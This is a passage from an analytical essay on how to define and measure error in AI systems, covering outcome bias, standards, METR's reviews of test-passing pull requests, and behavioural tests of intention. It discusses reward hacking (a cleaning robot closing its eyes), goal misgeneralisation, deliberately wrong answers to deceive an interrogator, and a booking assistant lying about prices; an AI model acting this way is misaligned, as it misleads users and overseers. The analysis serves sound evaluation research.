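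In all these experiments, people judged other people. A person who grades an AI agent's transcript may have the same bias, but the experiments did not test that. Hiding the ending from a grader who is supposed to judge the decision would be an easy precaution. For decisions that turn out badly, Baron and Hershey similarly suggest re-analysing the decision from the decision maker's position at the time.

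### Averages over many trials

Defenders of outcome-based measurement can reply that luck evens out over many decisions. Baron and Hershey partly agree. They say that an outcome is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and that outcomes can also reveal the odds in a series of similar decisions. Someone who draws repeatedly from the mystery deck learns how many red cards it holds, unless they already know its composition. Judging by outcomes is therefore not always a bias, and Lipshitz (1995) argues in *Judgment by Outcomes* that researchers can study the practice without first deciding whether it is one.

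Averaging over many operations reduces the effect of luck on the death rate. If the bypass operation has an 8% risk of death, 100 operations will usually result in between about 3 and 13 deaths. Over 10,000 operations, the death rate will usually be within about half a percentage point of 8%. If a hospital with similar patients had a 12% death rate over that many operations, luck would be a poor explanation, and an investigator would have good reason to look for a fault.

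The average death rate measures a policy rather than a single decision. If operating was the right choice for all 10,000 patients, about 800 of them still died after a sound decision. An investigator who counted each death as an error would be wrong every time, even though the overall death rate was accurate. A death rate of 8% is a good result only if the alternatives are worse.

Averages are least reliable when harm is rare and runs are few. Suppose a model causes a serious harm in one run out of 1,000, and the runs are independent. The chance that an evaluator sees no harm in 100 runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

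Differences in severity make the problem worse. If model A causes $1 of damage in one run out of ten, and model B causes $1,000 of damage in one run out of 1,000, the expected damage per run is 10 cents for A and $1 for B. Yet in a test of 100 runs, B will usually cause no damage, while A will almost certainly cause some. An evaluator who ranked the models by observed damage would therefore usually choose B, even though its expected damage is ten times as high.

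More runs do not help if the test conditions prevent lasting harm. If every test folder has a backup, an agent that deletes the wrong folder will cause no lasting loss, however many times it is run. More runs only give a more precise estimate of average harm where backups exist. Counting exceedances would help, as it does for airlines, because wrong deletions are more common than lost accounts. But the evaluator then has to decide which deletions were wrong without relying on harm to identify them.

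### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A similar problem affects benchmarks that mark only a model's final answer. The answer is the outcome, and a model can reach the right one by luck or by a method that happens to work. For example, a pupil asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and write 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the shared digit is invalid, but it also gives correct answers for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so the pupil would get full marks on a test of these four fractions. On 13/39, the same method gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

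A simple model shows how much this can inflate a score. Let *s* be the share of questions on which an AI model reasons soundly, and assume that sound reasoning always leads to the right answer. Let *g* be the chance that faulty reasoning leads there anyway. The expected score is then:

score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

On a multiple-choice test with four options, faulty reasoning might amount to a blind guess, so *g*, the probability that it gives the correct answer, is 0.25. If the model reasons soundly on 60% of the questions, its expected score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. Faulty reasoning would account for 10 of those 70 percentage points, or one in seven correct answers.

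Running the test more often does not remove this inflation, because the average converges on 70%, which is the true rate of correct answers but not of sound reasoning. Requiring a written number instead of a choice between options makes blind guessing much less likely to succeed, but it does not protect against a shortcut that fits the test, like crossing out the sixes.

How much this matters depends on how the score will be used. Someone who needs only the answers, and only to questions like those in the test, can rely on the 70% score. But a developer can't rely on it to predict how the model will do on new problems, because a shortcut may stop working when the questions change. Training on final-answer marks is also risky, because it rewards crossing out the sixes as much as dividing correctly.

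An evaluator can expose some of these cases by changing the numbers in a question and seeing whether the model still gets it right. The evaluator still only has to mark answers, and the pupil would have got 13/39 wrong. Marking the written steps as well as the answer would reveal the pupil's mistake even on 16/64. But the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and the grader needs a rule for which steps are valid.

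## Error as a departure from a standard

Under a standard-based definition, a departure from a rule counts as an error whatever the actor intended and whatever the outcome. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes makes an error by the rules of arithmetic, even though the answer is right and the pupil carried out the method as planned. Reliability engineers, computer scientists and translators have each developed a version of this definition.

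### Tolerance limits

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at the tasks on which a plant's safety depends, so it needs a definition that lets analysts count errors. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted the field's best-known manual, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The final 1983 edition treats an error as an action outside the tolerance limits that the system sets.

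The definition uses limits rather than a single correct value because people never perform a task exactly the same way twice. Suppose an operator has to set a pump to 100 litres a minute, and the plant works safely between 90 and 110. Settings of 98 and 103 are acceptable, and 112 is an error. The limits apply to the setting itself, so 112 is an error even if it causes no problems.

With the limits fixed, an analyst can estimate the probability of an error by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities to make one. If operators leave the pump outside its limits three times in 1,000, the probability is 0.003. If a colleague checks each setting and misses one bad setting in ten, the probability that a setting is bad and the checker misses it is 0.003 × 0.1, or 0.0003. This assumes that the checker misses one in ten whoever set the pump. A checker who trusts a colleague and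 misses half the bad settings would raise the probability fivefold, to 0.0015. Swain and Guttmann warn that inexperienced analysts most often go wrong by ignoring how people in a plant affect one another. They also admit that most of their probabilities are extrapolations from related data or their best judgement.

In the handbook, intention still determines whose actions the analyst studies, although the limits determine whether an action was wrong. The handbook excludes malevolent behaviour because its subject is "people who intend to do the correct thing but sometimes fail". If a saboteur sets the pump to 150, the act exceeds the limits, but an analyst using the handbook would not include it in the error rate.

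### Fault, error and failure

Computer scientists who study dependability, the ability of a system to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, use three words where everyday English often uses one. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper, define them as follows:

- A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service.
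- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the cause of an error, whether investigators have established it or only suppose it.

Suppose a programmer types the wrong tax rate for Norway into a shop's software. The wrong rate is a fault, and it stays dormant until a Norwegian customer places an order. The program then calculates a wrong total, and that total, held in memory, is an error. When the shop sends the customer an invoice with the wrong total, the service has failed.

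Many errors never cause a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. A system may contain redundancy, such as a second program that recalculates every total, or it may never use the part of its state that is wrong. If a customer cancels an order before the shop sends the invoice, an error in the total does no damage.

In this vocabulary, most of what AI evaluators call errors are failures. A wrong answer that reaches the user is a failure, while a wrong intermediate result that the model corrects before answering is only an error. A grader who marks only final answers therefore counts failures and misses the errors that the model corrected.

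The paper also distinguishes failures by whether the content of a service is wrong or arrives too early or too late, and by whether the failure comes with a warning. If a model shows a message that it could not finish a calculation, it has failed, but the user knows not to rely on the result. If it gives a wrong total without a warning, the user may pay that amount.

Bakhtiari (2025), in *Fault, error, and failure*, applies the three terms to radiotherapy, where professional reports use them inconsistently. A fault is the start of a problem in one report and the end of it in another. His example is the daily check of a treatment beam's output. The output differs from its baseline every day, but he counts a difference as an error only if it exceeds 5%.

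Under a 5% limit, a beam that is 4.9% off is acceptable and one that is 5.1% off is in error, although the doses are almost the same. If a clinic lowered the limit to 3%, it would probably record more errors without any change in the machine. Staff need a limit to know when to act, but two clinics can compare their error counts only if they use the same one.

Bakhtiari adds that the error becomes a failure when a physicist sees it on the monitor. If nobody looks, it remains an error and continues to spread through the system until its effects appear in patients. By this definition, a clinic could reduce its count of failures, at least for a while, by checking its monitors less often. The 2004 scheme, by contrast, allows for failures that nobody signals, so a patient who receives 6% too much radiation has already received incorrect service, whether or not a physicist has looked.

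### Marking a translation

A sentence usually has several good translations, so a grader cannot mark a translation wrong just because it differs from a reference version. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for assessing human and machine translations, gives graders a list of error types. Graders mark each error in the translation and record its type and severity. The types include accuracy (the translation changes, adds or omits meaning), terminology (it departs from agreed terms) and linguistic conventions (it breaks rules of grammar or spelling).

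Suppose a grader assesses a 200-word English translation of a German medicine leaflet and finds three errors. A common set of weights gives 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.

| Problem in the translation | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three times a day", where the German says "twice a day" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| "Pill", where the client's list of terms requires "tablet" | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
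| "Recieve" | Linguistic conventions | Minor | 1 |

The penalty is 7 points over 200 words, or 0.035 points per word. One common formula subtracts this from 1 and multiplies by 100:

score = 100 × (1 − 7/200) = 96.5

If another grader rates the wrong dose as critical, the penalty rises to 27 points and the score falls to 86.5. A client who requires at least 95 would accept the translation after the first assessment and reject it after the second, even though both graders found the same three errors.

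Each of the three errors departs from a different standard. "Recieve" breaks a spelling rule that applies to everyone, "pill" is wrong only because this client asked for "tablet", and the dose is wrong because it differs from the German text. To rate the severity of the dose error, a grader must consider what might happen to a patient who takes three tablets a day. The score therefore depends partly on an estimate of the outcome, even though the grader identified the error without one.

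### The case for judging by a standard

An evaluator can publish a standard before anyone takes the test. The translator who receives the client's list knows that using "pill" will lose a point, and can object to the list before starting work. Fixing the standard in advance also reduces the risk of the outcome bias that researchers found among anaesthesiologists and supervisors of trainee doctors. A reviewer can compare a prescription with a written maximum dose without knowing whether the patient recovered.

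Different graders can also apply the same standard, and automated tests make this easier. METR's *Research Update* (2025) notes that evaluators can reuse such tests on each new AI system and run them quickly without manual review. Human graders who use a written scheme such as MQM still have to exercise judgement and may disagree, so their results are less repeatable than a program's.

The same standard can apply to people and machines. A maximum dose is the same for a nurse and an automatic dispenser, and an inspector doesn't need to ask whether the dispenser meant to exceed it.

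Defining error as a departure from a standard allows direct comparison between models and people. A client who wants to know whether a model translates as well as a professional can give graders both translations without revealing which is which. An intention-based definition would first require some account of what the model was trying to do.

### Wrong, incomplete and conflicting rules

Following a faulty procedure exactly can be the wrong thing to do. A system can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, which Avižienis and colleagues attribute to a fault in the specification, such as an unwarranted assumption, an inconsistency or a typing mistake. People may discover the fault only when the system does something harmful.

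For this reason, they judge failure by the system's function, which is what people intend it to do, rather than by the written description of that function. If the specification for the shop's software gives the wrong tax rate, a program that uses that rate complies with the document but still fails to charge the right tax. However, an investigator can then no longer settle every dispute by consulting the document, and the paper acknowledges that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Judging failure by function also reintroduces intention, although it is the intention of the people who commissioned the system, not of the system itself.

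A specification can also be too strict. An American project to replace ageing air traffic control systems initially limited complete outages to three seconds a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to five minutes. A system that was down for one minute a year would have failed the original requirement but met the later one. Avižienis and colleagues cite the original limit as an example of an unjustifiably high requirement, the kind that raises costs and can cause a project to fail.

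Procedures can be incomplete too, and skilled workers often fill the gaps. Massaiu distinguishes actual standards, the existing rules and procedures, from ideal standards, the system's objectives and principles. Workers may depart from the actual standard while serving the ideal one. His examples include unwritten good practices, actions that recover a system from trouble, harmless shortcuts, and adaptations of rules that do not fit the case.

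Rules may also conflict. Suppose one rule requires the operator in the valve example to keep valve X closed, and another limits the pressure in the tank behind it. The pressure approaches the limit, and only opening valve X will reduce it. Either choice will breach a rule, so someone who counts departures will record an error in both cases. To decide whether the operator chose correctly, an investigator has to rank the rules, probably by comparing the harm from released gas with the harm from a burst tank.

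Counting only departures from procedure also leaves out what people do to prevent or limit harm. Swain and Guttmann observe that in accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, people not only started the accidents and made them worse but also limited the damage. If an operator prevents a disaster with an action that no procedure covers, the success is not counted, and the action may even be counted as an error.

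These cases do not justify ignoring procedures whenever a worker thinks it best. The operators at Chernobyl also had a reason for carrying on with their test, but they misunderstood the reactor. An investigator who judges a departure by the system's objectives must check whether it was likely to serve them, given what the worker could have known. Written rules are useful because they make this difficult assessment unnecessary in ordinary cases.

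### Tasks defined by examples

A programmer writing tax software can work from the rates and the formula, but developers of a system that learns often have only examples. Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so developers train a network on photographs in which people have labelled the pedestrians.

The labelled photographs leave part of the task undefined. Suppose every pedestrian in them is standing or walking. A rule that detects upright human figures and a rule that detects people would both fit all the examples. The two rules would give different results for someone who has fallen in the road. Almost everyone would say the car should detect that person, but that conclusion comes from knowing why the car needs to detect pedestrians, not from the photographs.

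The function-based definition of failure still works here, because a car that fails to detect the person has not done what its makers intended. Identifying the fault is harder. The camera works, the programmers may have made no coding mistake, and the network calculates what training led it to calculate. An investigator can locate the fault in the training photographs, which omit people who have fallen, but this requires judging what an adequate set would have contained. The developers probably had no complete specification for the photographs either.

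The same difficulty arises with instructions to language models. A user who asks for a summary of a long document may not specify its length, its readers or which details matter. A grader can check whether the summary contains false statements, but has to supply a further standard to decide whether it left out something important.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in a road vehicle without a malfunction. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Under ISO 21448, a system that works as designed may still be inadequate because its performance is limited, as when a camera cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, or because its specification is incomplete, as when it omits people lying in the road. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road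 because the car can steer itself.

Manufacturers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions, such as low sun, that could trigger hazardous behaviour. They classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. For known hazards, they can improve the design or restrict where the system operates. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests. They aim to gather enough evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they do not need a complete description of correct driving to do so.

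Whether these hazards arise "without a fault" depends on how "fault" is defined. Avižienis and colleagues would call the missing requirement about people lying in the road a specification fault. ISO 21448 treats such a gap separately from a malfunction because repairing or replacing the camera would not help if it already meets its specification.

The approach has limits as a definition of error. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision applies to a system over many hours of driving, so it does not settle whether the car should have braked at a particular moment. Engineers can search systematically for hazardous driving scenarios because driving has a fairly narrow purpose. A general-purpose language model may draft contracts and debug programs, so a list of its hazardous situations would be much harder to complete.

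### Automated tests and maintainers' judgement

Software offers unusually direct evidence of how much the choice of standard matters. In open-source projects, developers submit proposed changes as pull requests, and maintainers decide which ones to merge into the shared code. Maintainers check whether a change works, is readable and follows the project's conventions. Coding benchmarks usually run automated tests instead. METR has compared the two standards twice.

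In the 2025 comparison, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests used to grade its work, which the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent's average success rate was 38%, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

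METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers, who were METR staff rather than the projects' maintainers, roughly estimated that these four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each.

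METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study with real maintainers ("PRs" are pull requests and "main" is the shared code). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written for 95 of the issues. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each pull request, although they may sometimes have guessed.

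The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR used this figure as a baseline. If maintainers would accept a model's solutions to 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The original human solutions all pass the automated tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

The adjusted scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some rejections concerned style or project conventions. In other cases, the change broke other code or did not resolve the issue, so the tests had also missed functional failures.

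The gap grows when METR converts the results into a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model succeeds at it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, the horizon is about 50 minutes based on the tests and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Most tasks in the benchmark fall within a narrow range of lengths, so METR considers these estimates less stable than its usual ones. It is more confident that the tests overstate the horizon than it is about the size of the difference.

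Neither study shows that models can't write acceptable code. Each model in the 2026 study had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems, and newer models may perform differently. The maintainers lacked some of their usual automated checks. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. Ignoring missing tests would not have changed the 2025 result, because each of the 15 pull requests had at least three kinds of problem.

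The maintainers' standard is stricter, but it is not right for every purpose. METR notes that many software projects do not need the documentation and code quality that large, mature projects require. Someone who wants a script to rename a folder of photographs once may care only whether it works. A maintainer has to consider the people who will read and change the code for years, and so may count a pull request that nobody can understand as an error, even if it works and passes every test.

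Automated tests can also reject good work. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. METR asked maintainers to review 31 pull requests, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The sample was small and not random, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens across the benchmark.

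## Whether a system without intentions can err

A maintainer can reject a model's pull request without asking what the model meant to do, but under an intention-based definition, whether the model made an error depends on what it intended. If an error is an act that did not go as its actor intended, and a language model intends nothing, then a model that deletes the wrong folder has made no error.

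Few evaluators would accept that a system without intentions cannot err, and they have several ways to avoid that conclusion. They can judge the model only by outside standards, or by the intentions of the people it serves. They can ascribe intentions to the model itself when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Or they can follow the example of the law, which often holds people to a standard of conduct whatever they intended.

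### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output is a false statement. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which by definition never break down, so the claim is true for errors of functioning. But a machine that works as designed could still make an error of conclusion, for example by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

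An error of conclusion requires someone to attach a meaning to the output, but it does not require the machine to intend anything. The statement "0 = 1" is false whatever the machine intended. Turing also expected that a machine that generalised from experience would sometimes reach false results. Language models fit his description well. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong even if every chip in the data centre worked correctly.

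Knowing that an answer is false does not always settle whether it is an error. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. A machine that was too good at arithmetic would give itself away, so Turing expected a machine programmed for the game to get some sums wrong deliberately. Suppose the interrogator asks for 34 + 57, which is 91. The false answer 81 would help the machine pass as human, because it looks as if someone forgot to carry the one. The answer 6,000 is also false, but it would expose the machine and so fail at the game. Turing suggests that a mechanical fault would probably show up as a poor choice of which mistake to make.

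Other acts, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, are neither true nor false. To call the deletion an error, an evaluator needs to know what the agent was for.

### Whether software can malfunction

In *Miscomputation*, the philosophers of computing Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify the ways a program can go wrong by the level at which they arise, from the design of a system to its physical operation. They argue that "malfunction", as philosophers usually apply it to artefacts, covers only one type of failure. In a later paper with Luciano Floridi, they concluded that software, strictly speaking, does not seem able to malfunction.

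*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) begins with ordinary artefacts. An artefact dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth will sometimes fail to start the car. An artefact misfunctions if it does its job but also has a harmful and avoidable side effect. For example, a camera may take good pictures but overheat.

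Floridi and colleagues' main example from software is a program that should multiply two numbers but adds them because of a programmer's slip. Given 3 and 4, every copy of the program returns 7 instead of 12, so no copy is less reliable than the others. They therefore judge each copy by the function it actually computes, which is addition, and conclude that it works correctly and that the error is the programmer's. If a damaged disk corrupts one copy, they attribute the fault to the hardware.

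They allow that a type of software can misfunction in a looser sense, by comparison with similar software. If one word processor restarts whenever a user switches from English to Hebrew and indents the text, and a rival program does not, the restart is an avoidable side effect. They add that the comparison can be with a program that does not exist but could, as long as it would meet the same requirements. This is their reply to the objection that a word processor with no rivals could never misfunction.

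The strict argument implies that a language model's wrong answer is never a malfunction of the copy that gave it, because every copy has the same parameters. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to reinstall the model, but it doesn't help in marking the answer. If a program's function is whatever it computes, no program can fail to perform its function, and a calculator that adds when it should multiply is faultless. Floridi and colleagues avoid this result by comparing the design with its specification. However, developers do not choose a language model's parameters one by one, so there may be no equivalent of a programmer typing a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign.

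The looser sense applies more easily to models, but whether something counts as a misfunction then depends on the available technology. Floridi and colleagues say that an oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions because other ovens don't, whereas a petrol car that pollutes does not misfunction if drivers have no comparable alternative. They expected this to change as cleaner cars became widely available at similar cost. By the same reasoning, an invented citation would count as a misfunction only once developers could build comparable models that didn't invent citations, without extraordinary effort. But the citation was just as false before then, because the comparison tests whether developers could have done better rather than whether the answer was right.

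Some philosophers have argued that miscomputation does not exist, only hardware faults and design errors. Even if they are right, 7 is the wrong answer if somebody wanted the program to multiply. The standard in this case is that person's intention, which is outside the machine.

### Intentions borrowed from principals

An intention-based definition of error can still apply to a system without intentions if the intention belongs to a principal, meaning a party whose goals the system should serve. Massaiu's definition of human error allows the intended goal to come from someone other than the actor.

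*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, took a similar approach. It described an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. In one example, a cleaning robot earns a reward for seeing no mess and so might close its eyes. The robot does what the reward encourages. In Reason's terms, the designer has made a mistake, because the reward was an inadequate plan for getting the room clean.

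That account refers to a single designer, but a language model often has at least three principals, who may want different things. Suppose a developer trains a model, a travel company deploys it as a booking assistant, and a traveller asks it for the cheapest room in Lyon. The developer wants the model not to tell users anything false. The company wants to sell rooms in its partner hotels. The cheapest room in the city costs €60, and the cheapest at a partner hotel costs €80.

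| The model's answer | Developer | Travel company | Traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the €60 room | No error | Error | No error |
| Recommends the €80 room as the cheapest at a partner hotel | No error | No error | Error |
| Recommends the €80 room as the cheapest in Lyon | Error | No error | Error |

If the model gives each answer once, its error rate is one in three for both the developer and the company, and two in three for the traveller. The developer and the company disagree about which answer was wrong. The company's verdicts also depend on which of its goals the evaluator counts. If the company cares about its reputation as well as its sales, it might object to the lie in the last row.

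According to *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter from Google's guidebook for designers of AI products, what users consider an error depends on their expectations. A listener who thinks a music service draws only on her favourite songs may see a new genre as an error, while another listener may welcome it. Google uses the term "context error" when the system works as its makers intended but the user perceives an error. For instance, an app might find a friend's flight confirmation in a user's email and add the flight to the user's calendar. Designers can change the app, or they can remove the error without changing the software by explaining the app better to new users, so that they expect the calendar entry.

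Google's guidebook describes "background errors", which neither the user nor the system notices, such as a wrong search result that the user cannot recognise as wrong. The result meets the user's expectations but not their goal, which was to get a correct one. Expectations are therefore a weaker standard than goals. An evaluator who uses the user's intention to define errors should compare the output with what the user was trying to achieve, since complaints will miss background errors. Google recommends a separate quality-assurance process to find them.

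One objection is that there may be no relevant intention to borrow. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a law article, points out that people increasingly use AI where no individual can plausibly have intended the precise act that caused a legal dispute. For judging errors, though, a general goal is often enough. The traveller did not have a particular hotel in mind, but she wanted the cheapest room, and that goal rules out the €80 one. The objection is stronger when a request is as vague as "a nice weekend in Lyon", which dozens of plans would satisfy.

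An evaluator also cannot use borrowed intentions to separate slips from mistakes. The traveller's goal shows that the €80 recommendation failed her, but not whether the model followed a bad plan, such as searching only partner hotels, or carried out a good plan badly, perhaps by misreading €60 as €90. To apply Reason's categories to the model, the evaluator would need evidence of what the model itself was trying to do.

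### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such evidence can come from behaviour. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, someone who knows little about a chess computer's circuits can still predict that it will move its queen out of danger.

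Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a language model "really" has intentions over and above the patterns in its behaviour.

Critics object that the intentional stance lets too many things count as having intentions. An observer can predict a thermostat's behavior by saying it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. A common reply is that this intentional description adds nothing, since anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict it just as well. Nobody has an equally simple description of how a large language model works.

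The stance assumes rationality, which poses a harder problem for a definition of error. An observer can always revise the intention to fit an unexpected act. Suppose an agent is filing invoices by date and files one by supplier. If the observer concludes that the agent meant to file that one by supplier, the act no longer counts as an error, and the same reasoning would explain away every other error. The observer therefore has to establish the intention from other evidence. If the agent filed the other 99 invoices by date, the odd one looks like a slip. If it filed every invoice from that supplier the same way, the observer might reasonably conclude that it was following a different rule.

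### A behavioural test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more exact way to infer intentions. The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it acts to bring it about. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would have no reason to prefer that action to an alternative.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

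The formal definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative it could have followed. Let U be the expected utility of a policy, meaning how well it serves the agent's goals on average. The agent intended a set of outcomes if, for some π′:

U(π) ≤ U(π′, with those outcomes guaranteed)

The outcomes are guaranteed only in certain circumstances, and both the set of outcomes and the set of circumstances must be as small as possible. This requirement excludes side effects. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money, not starting the fire would be as good for him as starting it, so the set of outcomes doesn't include the car.

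Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a video service whose algorithm scores 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. Half the users like comedy and half like drama. Users watch the genre they like, and everyone watches addictive videos. If the algorithm shows everyone addictive videos, its expected score is 1. Always showing comedy would score 0.5, because the drama fans wouldn't watch. If the drama fans were certain to watch anyway, the comedy policy would score 1, as good as the actual policy. Under the definition, the algorithm therefore intended the drama fans to watch. A comparison with always showing drama gives the same result for the comedy fans.

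Whether a system counts as having an intention under the definition depends on which alternative policies the evaluator considers. Suppose the only alternative is to show each user what that user likes. This policy scores 1 even when no outcome is guaranteed, so under the definition there is no intention to make anyone watch. An evaluator who reports an intention should therefore also report the alternatives considered.

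This definition depends on the agent's own beliefs about causes and effects, which are hard to examine in an AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which the evaluator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent would always choose the best policy once the outcome is guaranteed, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

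They apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on these levels, it kept running to the end of the level. So getting the coin was not, on its own, the agent's reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin.

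The first agent failed if judged by its designers' intention, because it ignored the coin, but succeeded if judged by the intention its behaviour suggests, which was to reach the end of the level. A developer who knew only that the agent had missed the coin might try to improve its jumping, although its skills were fine and its goal was wrong.

### Evidence of intention in a language model

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They told it that a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, unless he was allergic. The response changed once medical help was guaranteed, which is evidence that GPT-4 intended to make the user seek help.

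In another test, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. The apple case is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to any change in the prompt.

These exchanges illustrate the method but are weak evidence about GPT-4 and even weaker evidence about newer models. A stronger test would repeat each prompt many times and include a control for the added words. Suppose a model tells the user to call an ambulance in 95 of 100 runs. If that falls to 10 when the prompt adds that an ambulance is already coming, but only to 94 when it adds that a neighbour is coming to feed the cat, the guarantee of medical help probably explains the change. If it also falls to 10 with the neighbour, the model is probably just sensitive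 to extra text. The evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Repetition does not remove every difficulty. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no intention of teaching anyone to make it. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence may have led it to give avoiding harm more weight than being helpful, in which case it may have intended to teach the user after all. We cannot tell from the exchange alone which explanation is right.

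The method has two further limits as a basis for judging errors. Its link to an agent's beliefs depends on the agent choosing the best policy in every variation, so the link is least reliable for systems that often choose badly. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for the result to hold approximately, but they accept that it is unclear how far language models meet the assumption. The formal behavioural test also concerns outcomes that the agent brings about, whereas an error requires an intended outcome that did not happen. An evaluator would have to establish the intention in successful runs and assume that the model had the same intention in the failed one, which is reasonable if the prompts were similar.

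More recent work has looked for persistence as another sign of intention. Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents keep a consistent objective after repeated failures, and whether they develop negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. They report evidence of both. Persistence complements the test of guaranteed outcomes. An agent that wants to book a room should stop searching once it has one, and try another hotel if the first is full. Neither test shows that the agent is conscious, and Gervais and Nay explicitly make no such claim.

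### Objective standards in law

Courts often have to decide cases without knowing what someone was thinking, and the law has developed ways to do so. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose using these methods for AI. They worry that if liability depends on intention, people might escape it by using programs that have none.

They recommend two existing strategies. The law can ascribe an intention to someone regardless of what that person actually intended, or it can apply an objective standard of conduct, such as the care a reasonable person would take. In either case, the people and companies that design, deploy or use the program are responsible. Replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower the standard. A firm whose human advisers must act with the highest care for their clients would owe the same care if it used a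 model.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers what people intended. Public figures in the United States who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Without this requirement, people might be too afraid of lawsuits to say things that are true and useful. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of being sued.

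Their main example is a model that responds to a request for someone's crimes by inventing a list. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model lied or was reckless. They also reject a comparison with a careless journalist, because a language model does not research its subject as a journalist should. They compare it to a defectively designed product, and ask whether each party took reasonable care:

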